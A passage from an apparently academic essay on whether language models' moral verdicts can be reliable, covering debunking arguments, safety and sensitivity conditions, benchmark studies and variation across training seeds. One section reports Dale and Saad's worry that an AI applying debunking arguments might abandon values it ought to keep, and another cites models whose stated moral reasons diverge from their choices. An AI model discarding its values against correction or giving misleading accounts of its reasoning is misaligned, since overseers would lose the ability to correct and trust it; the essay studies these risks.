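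Frank and Klincewicz point out that a machine that simulates human judgment, unlike their moral microscope, is compatible with every metaethical position. This is because the simulator's builder wants to reproduce features of human psychology, whether or not that psychology tracks moral facts. The training formulas make language models simulators of this kind, although pretraining reproduces what people write, which is not always what they think.

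Even if a model trained in this way turned out to be a microscope, it would be hard to tell, as Frank and Klincewicz explain. We could check its answers only against our other values, principles and judgments about cases, and then we would have to ask whether to trust the machine more than our own careful conclusions. They suggest that a machine might at least avoid distortions such as scope insensitivity, where our sympathy for each victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. However, we can call this a distortion only if we assume that each victim matters equally. Pretraining also wouldn't remove it, because a model that matches human writing will reproduce the same pattern.

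### Training compared with natural selection

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common if those who have it leave more surviving offspring, so a moral belief affects selection only through what it leads people to do. A mother who thinks she has a duty to feed her baby and one who simply enjoys it may raise equally healthy children. Selection therefore acted on human moral opinion only loosely, over many generations. Gradient descent acts directly on the sentences that state moral opinions, since a model that gives "permissible" a high probability where writers put "wrong" has a higher loss straight away.

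This looseness leaves room for culture and argument to shape moral beliefs. Many people believe that the suffering of distant strangers matters, although the belief probably did little to help their ancestors reproduce. A realist might credit such beliefs to reasoning rather than selection. The training text also contains the arguments that persuaded people, and a model can learn to repeat and extend them. But learning to predict a bad argument lowers the loss as much as learning to predict a good one if people wrote them equally often, and raters can reward only what they find convincing.

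Another difference is that natural selection has no aims, whereas developers usually want their models to give morally good answers. This may well make models better behaved, but it does not give moral facts any influence over training, because developers act on their own beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs have the same sorts of causes as everyone else's. So a realist who faces a version of Street's dilemma about training cannot reply that gradient descent favoured models that detected causally inert moral facts.

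The reliability of a model's moral verdicts depends partly on the reliability of human moral beliefs. If those beliefs are mostly true, a model that copies them may be mostly right as well, and if they are not, copying them more accurately will not help. But training data can misrepresent what people believe, because novelists write speeches for murderers, angry people post more than contented ones, and developers decide which text to include and whose ratings to collect. Users also ask about situations that nobody has written about, where a model may generalize from human opinion differently than people would.

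### Debunking arguments and alignment

Dale and Saad ask what arguments about the evolution of morality mean for the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They present evolutionary debunking arguments as likening natural selection to a pill designed to make someone believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning about the pill would undercut her belief. Some of these arguments target all moral values, and others target only particular ones, such as egoism, the wish for retribution, or favouritism towards our own species.

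The conclusion of an ambitious argument of this kind would be that our values are deeply mistaken in ways we cannot correct. Developers would then have no idea what values to give an AI. Telling it to follow whatever moral theory is true would not solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgment, to which the argument also applies. The ambitious conclusion goes too far, since undercutting a belief does not show that it is mistaken. Dale and Saad use it only as a simple illustration, and do not claim that such arguments are sound. Even an unsound argument could matter, for example if an engineer had misleading evidence that it was sound.

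More modest arguments could still affect which values developers should choose. If our low opinion of digital minds turned out to be a by-product of how our ancestors cooperated, that would be a reason to include those minds' preferences when we combine everyone's. But a critic who argues this way has to rely on some moral beliefs to decide what should replace the ones she has debunked.

Dale and Saad also apply their argument to the training methods themselves. A system that imitates people who don't respond well to debunking arguments will not learn to respond well either. To have it imitate people who do, developers need a set of good responses, but the experts disagree, and their answers are often too vague to train on. Human ratings have a similar problem, because most raters have never thought about debunking arguments. The problem with imitation applies fairly directly to language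 models, which learn from whatever philosophers and everyone else have written on the subject.

An AI that takes such arguments seriously could also apply them to its own values. It would know that people had shaped those values, and that people often influence one another in ways unrelated to the truth. Dale and Saad worry that an AI might then abandon values it ought to keep. Since a wrong change could be catastrophic in a powerful system, they would rather AIs changed their values too little than too much, and they recommend that people be able to correct the AIs.

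They also suggest a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks that may act only when most or all of the members agree. As a test, one could show the members invented evidence that the origin of our belief that early death is bad undermines our justification for it, then ask them to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required consensus, a single vote against would block the killing. The proposal might well prevent disasters, but it gives no member a way to find out whether early death is bad.

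### What studies of models' verdicts have measured

Several studies from 2026 examine what underlies models' moral answers. For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of 14 models, seven in both a pretrained and a post-trained version. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The difference gave a direction in the model's internal space for that concern. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty, for example, lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts.

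All 35 combinations of pretrained model and moral concern passed this test, although some only narrowly. Passing meant ranking a labelled post above an unlabelled one more than 55% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The directions existed before post-training, which strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five concerns in one Qwen model. Pushing models along each direction while they answered a moral questionnaire shifted their answers roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 cases, either towards the concern or away from it.

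This is good evidence that moral categories play a causal role inside the models, and that predicting text is enough to produce them. The training loss gives us reason to expect this, since a model that can tell a complaint about disloyalty from one about cruelty will predict the rest of each complaint better. But the categories come from human psychology and the labels from human readers, so someone who thinks sanctity has no moral importance could accept all of these results.

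*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared verdicts with the reasons people and models gave for them. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 items chosen from an existing ethics benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time.

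The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one item, a driver refuses to pay a toll because he has stolen the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across all items of this type, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

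We should not make too much of the gap, because people also give different reasons from one another. On everyday cases, the overlap in chosen principles was 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 among the annotators, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The commercial models resembled each other much more closely, at 0.69. Machidon and colleagues also warn that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models of all the sizes it tested gave explanations typical of the highest stages on a scale of moral development. Some did so even when their choices were typical of much lower stages. The paper suggests that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning, and calls this "moral ventriloquism".

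Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which professional philosophers had written criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet. Models' free-form answers had met only about 60% to 75% of these. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write the criteria themselves, the models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, although both were among the 13 models being scored. The average score of the models' original answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

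Some of this rise was bound to happen, because broader criteria are easier to meet and AI systems did both the rewriting and the scoring. The results for small models are more informative, since four of them covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' points, nearly as much as the leading models, even though their free-form answers scored below 60. Listing what people consider morally relevant seems to require little more than wide exposure to human writing. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

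Each of these studies compares models with something people supplied (labels, a majority verdict, or a philosopher's list), so none of them measures moral truth. If we changed our minds about which moral theory is true but kept those fixed, every score would stay the same, just as every gradient did. Machidon and colleagues say that they do not treat the majority verdict as moral ground truth. In one of their items, a man claims that he deserves to have his customer recommend him to others because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators judged this reasonable, and the three commercial models did not. The models' answer was scored as wrong, but many readers would agree with it. To find out which answer was right, we would have to use our own moral judgment about what the seller deserves.

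## Sensitivity and safety when the truths are necessary

Even without an independent list of moral truths to check a belief against, we can ask whether it would have been mistaken if things had gone differently. Sensitivity and safety are the two standard conditions of this kind. Philosophers usually illustrate them with contingent truths, such as what time it is, and both give odd results when applied to truths that could not have been otherwise.

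### The two conditions

Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity in 1981 as a requirement for knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains, he held that a person who believes *p* by a certain method knows *p* only if:

¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*)

Here ¬ means "not", B(*p*) means that she believes *p* by that method, and the boxed arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be". To evaluate a conditional like this, philosophers find the possible world most like ours in which the first part is true and check whether the second part is true there. Suppose a woman looks out of her window and believes there is a tree in her garden. Her belief is sensitive because in the most similar world without a tree, nobody planted one, so she would see a bare lawn and not believe there was a tree.

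Nozick described a case, also discussed in *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019), that shows why the method matters. A grandmother sees her grandson looking healthy and believes he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would still have believed he was well, but on their word rather than from seeing him. If we consider only situations in which she looks at the boy, her belief is sensitive, which seems right.

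Ernest Sosa proposed turning the conditional round, so that a belief is safe only if:

B(*p*) □→ *p*

In words, she would believe *p* only if *p* were true. We cannot evaluate this in quite the same way. If her belief is true, the world most like ours in which she holds it is our own, so every true belief would pass. Piller explains in *Beware of Safety* that defenders of safety therefore require the belief to remain true across a range of nearby worlds. Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows why this is useful. A woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. Her belief is unsafe because, had she looked a few minutes earlier, she would have wrongly concluded the same thing.

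Timothy Williamson says that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, and his version of safety allows no errors in any nearby world. Duncan Pritchard's version allows a few, provided none occurs in the closest worlds.

A belief can meet either condition without meeting the other. Alvin Goldman imagined Mary, whose unreliable thermometer happens to show her correct temperature of 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about her temperature, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another nearby world she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong answer, so her belief is unsafe. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is safe if you aren't one in any nearby world, but it is not sensitive, because you would still believe it if you were one.

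### Why necessary truths pass automatically

The hundredth decimal digit of pi is 9. Suppose a student who has no idea what it is rolls a ten-sided die, gets a 9, and so believes that the digit is 9.

To test her belief for sensitivity, we need to find the nearest world in which the digit is not 9, but there isn't one, because pi has the same digits in every possible world. On the standard interpretation, a conditional with an impossible first part is true whatever its second part is. So it is true that if the digit had not been 9, she would not have believed it was, and equally true that she would still have believed it was. Her belief passes the test only because the digit could not have been different. Nozick conceded that his condition could not be a requirement for knowing necessary truths.

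To test whether her belief is safe in Sosa's sense, we look at the nearby worlds where she believes the digit is 9. The digit is 9 in all of them, so she is never wrong. In most nearby worlds the die shows another number and she believes something false, but these worlds don't count because she doesn't believe the digit is 9.

Yet the student plainly doesn't know what the digit is, since she had a nine in ten chance of getting it wrong. *Global Safety* has a similar case, in which Paige works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays random answers and happens to display 156. Applying safety only to contingent truths, as Pritchard once did, doesn't solve the problem, because the paper also describes a case in which the truth is contingent. Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes it is green. Frogs could in principle have been red, but evolution has made every frog in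 the area green, and frogs from elsewhere could not easily have got there. His belief is therefore true in every nearby world in which he holds it, yet he doesn't know the frog's colour any more than Paige knows the product.

The same thing happens with "suffering is bad". If it is a basic moral truth, and so a necessary one, then anyone's belief in it is sensitive and safe in the simple senses, even if she chose it by tossing a coin. If it is false, nobody's belief in it meets these conditions. So for basic moral beliefs, the simple conditions test only whether the beliefs are true, not whether anyone was lucky to hold them.

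### Repairing the conditions

Pritchard later revised the condition so that a belief is safe only if the person could not easily have formed any false belief by the same method, whatever that belief was about. The student could easily have rolled a 3 and believed that the digit was 3, so her belief is now unsafe, and so is Paige's. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that this version still has trouble with necessary truths. One difficulty, raised in *Against global method safety*, is that some methods have only one possible result. The method that Lutz's hypnotist gave Connie is one of these.

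On this repair, a basic moral belief is only as safe as the other beliefs that come from the same source. Suppose a girl believes that suffering is bad because her grandmother told her. If her grandmother also told her, falsely, that it is wrong to marry outside the village, then the girl's method easily leads to error, so her belief about suffering is unsafe even though it could not have been false.

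Williamson's narrower repair counts only errors about similar propositions. Clarke-Doane and Baras adopt a version of it and give the example of someone who calculates tips using faulty rules. The rules happen to work for 20% of $9.98 but give wrong answers for other bills, so the belief that the tip is $2.00 is unsafe. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes counting only false answers to the same question. The question "What is the hundredth digit of pi?" has nine false answers, and the student could easily have given any of them.

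It is difficult to say what makes two propositions similar. *Global Safety* considers whether they are similar if the same sentence could express both, as "the deer is behind the rock" can express a truth now and a falsehood in a minute. But this doesn't help with Paige's sentence about 12 and 13, which always expresses the same proposition. Another suggestion is that a proposition is similar to a true one if both are true in some nearby world. That doesn't help either, since no false answer to a multiplication problem is true in any world. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, tests the existing proposals on one case of luck and one of knowledge, and argues that none gets either case right. Clarke-Doane and Baras offer no account of similarity, and think Williamson holds that no informative one is possible.

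In ethics, whether a belief is safe depends heavily on which questions we count as similar. People rarely give the wrong answer to "Is suffering bad?" But they disagree about "Does a stranger's suffering matter as much as a neighbour's?", so many of them are wrong whichever answer is correct. A belief that is safe when we count only answers to the first question may be unsafe when we also count answers to the second.

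The remaining repair applies to sensitivity and takes impossible suppositions seriously. If the hundredth digit of pi had been 3, it seems the student's die would still have landed on 9. Her belief is therefore insensitive, which is the verdict we wanted. Similarly, if suffering had not been bad, it seems we would still have thought it was. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagines two worlds identical except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people in both would think and act in the same ways. By this test, our basic moral beliefs are insensitive.

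It is difficult to avoid condemning everybody else's beliefs too. Hartry Field thinks we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different. In that case, a mathematician who has carefully computed the digits of pi does no better than the student with the die. Someone might object that a correct computation would have produced a 3 if the digit had been 3. But it is hard to know how to settle a disagreement about what would happen in an impossible situation.

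### Clarke-Doane's argument

Clarke-Doane uses sensitivity and safety to defend moral realism against critics such as Street and Joyce. His principle of modal security requires that an argument undermining our moral beliefs give us reason to doubt their sensitivity or safety. He grants that we can explain these beliefs without assuming their truth, but asks how this could give us such a reason. He answers separately for basic and non-basic moral beliefs.

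Clarke-Doane and Baras write basic moral truths in the form "for all *x*, if *x* is *F*, then *x* is *M*", where *F* is a non-moral description, *M* is a moral one, and the whole statement is necessary. Supervenience guarantees that some such truths exist, at least where *F* describes an act completely. However, a complete description might be infinitely long, so supervenience alone does not show that any principle people actually believe is necessary. For a short principle such as "suffering is bad", the realist must also claim that it is basic and does not depend, in some unstated way, on how things happen to be.

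Verdicts on particular acts are contingent, so the sensitivity test is not trivial for them. Clarke-Doane's example is the belief that George W. Bush's invasion of Iraq was wrong. Had the invasion not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral way, perhaps because Iraq was about to attack another country. People would have known about the difference and judged the invasion differently, so their belief is sensitive. This seems correct for someone who based her opinion on the facts about the war. But a partisan who would have condemned anything Bush did has an insensitive belief, and so does someone who would still object to factory farms even if hens felt nothing. How many particular verdicts are sensitive is partly a question for psychologists.

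Basic moral beliefs, if true, are trivially sensitive, for the reason already given. Their safety is harder to establish. On Clarke-Doane and Baras's definition, which differs from Sosa's, a belief that *p* is unsafe if we could easily have had a false belief about whether *p*. This could happen because *p* might easily have been false while we still believed it, or because we might easily have believed the opposite while *p* stayed true. A basic moral truth could not have been false, so our belief in it is unsafe only if we might easily have believed something else.

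Evolutionary accounts of morality suggest that we could not easily have held different views on some moral questions. For example, natural selection may have made it all but inevitable that we would think it bad to kill our offspring. If that belief is true and could not have been false, then we could not easily have been wrong about it. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, finds it ironic that evidence meant to discredit moral beliefs may be a sign that they are safe.

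The argument is good, but its conclusion is modest. Clarke-Doane claims only that being able to explain our basic moral beliefs without assuming their truth gives us no reason to think we could easily have had different ones. He doesn't claim that evolution made those beliefs inevitable. He also restricts the point about selection to "core" beliefs, like the one about killing one's children, and accepts that it may be hard to show that our moral beliefs in general are safe.

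Piller doubts the value of safety itself. He thinks philosophers have confused a feature of beliefs, being safely true, with a feature of believers, being safe from error. As inquirers, we want to get the right answers to our questions "whatever they are", so we must be able to tell one answer from another. Fred's belief about the frog is safely true in the simple sense, but he would be no use at sorting tomatoes. If natural selection had bound someone to believe that killing her children is wrong, she might be in much the same position. She could not easily be wrong about that, but it would not help her with a moral question that selection had left open.

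### Whether we could easily have believed otherwise

Ruse writes that if evolution had taken another path, we might well approve of what we now find horrific. Darwin makes a similar point about people raised like hive-bees. Clarke-Doane notes that, on one reading, they claim only that if we had held different basic moral beliefs, those beliefs would have been false. Every realist accepts this. To threaten safety, Ruse and Darwin must mean that we could *easily* have had different beliefs.

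The hive-bee example doesn't show that our moral beliefs could easily have been different. Evolution could have produced creatures among whom sisters felt a duty to kill their brothers, but not in a nearby possible world. Our ancestors were primates who raised a few children slowly, and a great deal of natural history would have had to change.

Cultural differences are a more serious threat. People with brains like ours have owned slaves with a clear conscience and enjoyed public executions. A person who thinks factory farming is wrong might have thought otherwise if she had grown up on a farm or had different friends at university. Clarke-Doane allows that moral disagreement could by itself give us reason to doubt that our beliefs are safe, without any speculation about where they came from.

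Some of these differences concern non-moral facts, such as how much hens suffer, but others seem to be basic. So moral beliefs probably vary in how safe they are. We could hardly have failed to think that agony is bad for the person in it, but we could easily have had a different view of how much a hen's agony matters. If these questions are similar enough, the repaired definition makes even the belief about a person's own agony unsafe. A realist who relies on evolution to protect core beliefs therefore has to explain why errors on similar questions don't make those beliefs unsafe.

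### Other ways for moral truths to vary

Another reply to Clarke-Doane is that metaphysical necessity is irrelevant. Street says that, as a conceptual matter, the truth about what we ought to do could have been anything. Someone who thinks that suffering is good has not thereby misunderstood the word "good". We can therefore ask what we would have believed in conceptually possible worlds, which we can intelligibly imagine even if they are metaphysically impossible. In such a world, suffering might not be bad, but natural selection would still have led us to believe that it was.

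Clarke-Doane replies that our beliefs about rocks fail this test too. Some metaphysicians deny that particles arranged in the shape of a rock ever make up a further object, a rock. Most philosophers think that this view is necessarily false if it is false at all, but we can still understand it. If it were true, we would still believe in rocks, because the particles would look and feel the same. Street says that her argument does not threaten beliefs about ordinary things such as cliffs and fires. If she applies this test to moral beliefs, she needs to explain why it does not also count against beliefs about ordinary things.

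This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to discredit morality alone. It is less effective against someone willing to be sceptical about abstruse questions in general. She might say that we have no idea whether particles make up rocks, but that this hardly matters because we know all we need to about where the particles are and how much it hurts to trip over them. She could not give up basic moral beliefs as easily, because we need them to decide what to do.

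Clarke-Doane adds that considering conceptually possible worlds makes little difference to whether particular verdicts are sensitive. In the nearest such world where Tom did nothing wrong to his dog, he presumably did not kick it, rather than kicking it and this being fine. Tom's neighbour would not have condemned him in that world, so her verdict is still sensitive.

Sensitivity is a harder problem for non-naturalists such as Fine and Rosen, who think that basic moral truths are only normatively necessary. On this view, there is a metaphysically possible world in which people with the same brains and history as ours believe that suffering is bad and are wrong. Our belief that suffering is bad therefore no longer passes the sensitivity test trivially, and it seems to fail.

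Comparing moral laws with laws of nature makes this look worse. If gravity had been slightly stronger, physicists would have measured a higher value for it, so their beliefs about gravity are sensitive. If the moral laws about suffering had been different, our beliefs about suffering would have stayed the same. The defender of normative necessity could still say that those beliefs are safe. When we ask what could easily have happened to a falling vase, we do not consider worlds with different laws of gravity, and perhaps we should hold moral laws fixed in the same way. Rosen's definition of normative necessity encourages this, since it holds moral truths fixed whatever else changes. But that is a decision about which worlds count as near, and a critic who thinks we might be wrong about the moral laws has little reason to accept it.

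Clarke-Doane responds to doubts about necessity by saying that believing basic moral truths are metaphysically necessary is as respectable a starting point as believing they are true, so critics have to argue against that belief. This is a fair reply to critics who accept that moral truths are necessary, as he says most do, but Fine and Rosen do argue against that belief.

### The generality problem

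Both conditions require us to hold the method fixed, but there are many ways to describe any method. This is called the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998 against reliabilism, the theory that justified beliefs come from reliable processes. *Global Safety* illustrates it with Tom, who takes a thermometer at random from a box and reads his temperature correctly. All the other thermometers in the box are broken. Tom could not easily have gone wrong if his method was to read that particular thermometer, but he was very lucky if it was to read a thermometer from the box.

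Suppose a woman believes slavery is wrong because it strikes her as obviously wrong. If her method is moral intuition, her belief looks unsafe, because slaveholders used the same method when slavery struck them as obviously fine. If her method is moral intuition after reading what former slaves wrote about their lives, errors are probably much rarer. We could even describe her method as whatever process leads people to believe that slavery is wrong. That method never produces a false belief if slavery is wrong, but describing methods this way would make every true belief in a necessary truth safe again, including the student's guess about pi.

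*Global Safety* proposes that we count only methods that exercise an intellectual virtue, a stable disposition to reach the truth in some field under suitable conditions, and only errors that the person could easily have made in her actual inquiry. On this proposal, Paige's method is relying on a calculator. That is usually a good way to do arithmetic, but her broken calculator could easily have misled her about the product. To apply the proposal to ethics, we would first have to know which dispositions tend to reach moral truths. A critic pressing the reliability challenge doubts that we know this.

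Williamson does not think we can judge whether two cases are similar without considering whether the person has knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never meant safety as an independent test for deciding who knows what. We may learn something about the structure of knowledge from his approach, but it cannot settle a dispute about whether anyone has moral knowledge, because each side will count different cases as similar. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that probably every serious theory of knowledge faces some form of the generality problem. Even so, the problem is worse in ethics. We can identify broken thermometers by comparing them with one we trust, but any check on a way of forming moral beliefs relies on other moral beliefs.

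With a language model, we can at least list the candidate methods precisely. One is answering with the finished set of weights. If the software always chooses the most probable next word, the model gives the same answer to the same question every time, so a model that correctly condemns torture for amusement could not easily have given the opposite answer to that exact question. It could still fail the repaired test, for instance by excusing torture when a user describes the victim as a foreigner. A broader candidate is the training recipe, and wrong verdicts from nearby training runs would then count too. The broadest is learning from human writing of any kind, which would include a model trained entirely on books by slaveholders. The same verdict from the same model may be safe on the first description and unsafe on the last.

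## How a model's moral verdicts vary across seeds, data and fine-tuning

A developer can repeat a language model's training and see whether its moral verdicts change. We can't raise the same child again, so to decide whether a person's opinion about factory farming is safe, we have to imagine how her life could easily have gone differently and guess what she would have thought. Repeating all of pretraining is too expensive for the largest models, but researchers have done it with small ones, and they have repeated the cheaper fine-tuning stage with bigger ones.

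### Counting the runs that go wrong

Take a moral claim *p* and a set of training runs close to the one that produced the model. For each run, we check whether the resulting model judges *p* true, judges it false, or makes no judgment. Then:

error rate on *p* = runs whose model is wrong about *p* ÷ all runs in the set

A verdict is safer when the error rate is lower, though Williamson's strict version of safety would require a rate of zero. An answer that only surveys the arguments isn't an error about *p*, but it contains no verdict that could be safe.

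Suppose a developer trains 100 models, changing only the random seed, and 70 of them judge that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong while 30 judge that it isn't. Either 30 or 70 models are mistaken, depending on whether buying it is wrong, so the error rate is at least 30% even if we don't know which verdict is right. For any split, the error rate is at least the smaller share.

This assumes that the claim is either true or false and that all 100 models are answering the same question. A relativist could say that each model is right by the standards it learned, but a non-naturalist can't. The 100 runs are also only a sample of the runs the developer could have made, so a minority of 30 in 100 is compatible with a long-run minority of anywhere from about 22% to 40%.

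A model that gives the majority verdict on factory farming may still be right. But training on the same data had roughly a 30% chance of producing the opposite verdict, so if the model is right, that is partly due to its random seed.

Suppose that 99 of the models judge torture for amusement to be wrong and one judges it acceptable. The error rate is either 1% or 99%, depending on which verdict is correct. Nearly everyone would say 1%, with good reason, but their reason is their own conviction about torture, not the models' agreement. A hundred models trained on books by slaveholders might agree just as closely that slavery is fine. So although disagreement between runs limits how reliable the training recipe can be, agreement does not guarantee any reliability. Whether agreement between models from different developers would count for more is a separate question. A realist who already assumes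 that torture is wrong can conclude that the verdict is safe, but the runs themselves cannot confirm that assumption.

Another limit of retraining is that it tests only how easily the model's verdict could have been different. All 100 runs take place in a world with the same farms, so they don't show how easily the claim itself could have been false. That doesn't matter for a basic moral truth, which could not have been false, but it does for the claim about factory-farmed meat. Farms might easily have adopted methods that spared hens most of their suffering, and a model trained on older text would still have condemned them.

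### Which runs count as nearby

The closest alternative to a trained model is one trained with a different seed, because the developer picks the seed arbitrarily. A model trained on another sample of the same corpus is nearly as close, because the web crawler could easily have fetched different pages from the same sites. A model fine-tuned on slightly different data is a bit further away. The developer might have hired other raters or included one more batch of examples.

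Training on a corpus from another century or culture is a much more remote possibility. Nobody building a chatbot today could easily have trained it only on Victorian books. If such a model approved of child labour, that would hardly make a current model's disapproval unsafe, though it would suggest how much the disapproval depends on who wrote the training text.

However, reruns with a new seed use the same human writing, and critics of moral knowledge say that people might easily have had other moral opinions. Suppose that most people today would be indifferent to cruelty to animals if a few energetic campaigners had not opposed it. A world with an indifferent corpus might then be quite close to ours, even though no developer in our world could have chosen that corpus. A model could give the same verdict with every seed and still have inherited an opinion that its human sources were lucky,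 or unlucky, to hold. Low variation between seeds is therefore evidence only about the error the model adds to whatever error was already in the text. Deciding how wide a range of runs to consider raises the generality problem again, but here each choice at least describes an experiment.

### Variation within one finished model

We can compare runs only if each model has a verdict, and a single answer doesn't establish that it does. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software can either take the most probable next word each time or draw one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how varied the draws are. The same weights can therefore produce an answer that condemns factory farming in one conversation and an answer that defends it in the next. Rewording the question or listing the options in a different order can also change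 the answer.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, dealt with this by asking about each dilemma in three wordings, with the two options in either order, and repeating every version ten times. They then averaged the 60 answers for each dilemma. Doing this for all 100 runs in the example would take 6,000 answers per claim, which is very little compute compared with the training. If a model's answers still depended on the wording or the order, at least some of them would have to be false, because the question would be the same each time. The model would also have no stable verdict to count.

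Sauter and Schirmer's study mainly tested how changing a moral dilemma affects models' verdicts. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The altered versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with members of the user's family. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the rule-breaking option 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. In a small survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people responded more to family ties (12.2 points) and vivid suffering (10.5) than to the benefits (8.3).

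These shifts need not be errors. Many people think it is permissible to do things for their own children that would be wrong to do for a stranger, and if they are right, an answer that changes with the relationship is an improvement. A strict utilitarian would disagree. So we need a moral premise to say whether sensitivity to context is a fault, though we don't need one to say that an answer shouldn't depend on which option is listed first.

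Answers that vary with the language of the question are less clear evidence of unreliability. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the same models a questionnaire about moral values in six languages. In Hindi, the models scored higher on sanctity than on their other concerns, while in Chinese they scored fairly high on all five. Conflicting answers could not all be right if the translations were exact, but words for purity or respect rarely have exact equivalents. *One Model, Many Morals* also treats the questionnaire as a supplementary check rather than direct evidence of a model's values.

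Philosophers who have applied safety to machine learning have also varied the inputs while keeping the trained model fixed. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This requires the algorithm to be right in similar situations where it would give the same output. His example is a program that diagnoses Covid from chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different collections, and the program learned to rely partly on the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It may be right most of the time, but a healthy patient who stood a little differently could easily have been diagnosed with Covid. Researchers have tested for this by combining healthy lungs with the background of an infected patient's X-ray.

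Grote, Genin and Sullivan call this use of epistemology promising in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. They also describe a related proposal by Stefan Buijsman, who thinks an output need only be reliable over a local range of cases, as long as the range is wide enough to rule out an accidental match with the input.

Vandenburgh's test would work for some moral verdicts. We could change only the victim's nationality in a description of a beating and see whether the model still condemned it. With X-rays, we can check who has Covid with a laboratory test, but we have to rely on moral judgment to say that nationality is part of the background. If torture for amusement is wrong in all possible situations, every model that calls it wrong would pass automatically. To find out whether a model was lucky to reach that verdict, we have to vary the training as well as the question.

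### Other seeds

No published study seems to have trained a model with many seeds and recorded its verdicts on moral claims. The 70–30 split is therefore invented, and the real figure is unknown. The available evidence comes from other subjects and from tests of how models behave.

The seed tends to matter most where models have learned least. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and tested whether they gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across more than 3,000 test conditions, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was only 0.020 on an accuracy-based score. But the average gap was 0.177 for one construction that the models got right 75.2% of the time (guessing would give 50%). If moral claims follow the same pattern, we should expect verdicts to vary little across seeds on torture and more on factory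 farming. The comparison is loose, because grammar has right answers that speakers mostly follow, while writers on factory farming are divided.

The spread between seeds can also be larger than the uncertainty researchers normally report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning procedure, changing only the seed. The models always output the most probable word, so any difference in scores had to come from training. The scores varied by roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. A released model comes from a single run, so if it scores 3 points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark of opposition to lying, the difference may be due to chance.

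Theory gives some reason to expect runs to converge, since two models that both matched human writing perfectly would also match each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the divergence between models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions became more alike, then moved sharply apart. The larger models' predictions later slowly converged again, and did so faster as model size increased, but the smaller models' never did. This is encouraging for today's models, which are far larger. But predictions converged less reliably for rare words and content words, which include moral terms like "cruel" and "permissible", than for common words like "the".

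The closest evidence on post-training concerns cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models with three seeds each and scored them on 32 biases. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual-knowledge scores did, and for some biases one seed scored near zero and another much higher. They then swapped the models' fine-tuning data. The resulting patterns of bias grouped much better by pretrained model than by fine-tuning data (0.104 against 0.028 on a standard measure, where random groups scored 0.014). If moral verdicts behave the same way, a developer would have to repeat pretraining, not just fine-tuning, to find much of the variation.

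Seeds can also affect how a model behaves. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same data with different seeds, then tested how it responded to harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. The seed mattered most for a small Llama model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Complying with a harmful request is different from judging it acceptable, so these figures are at best indirect evidence about verdicts.

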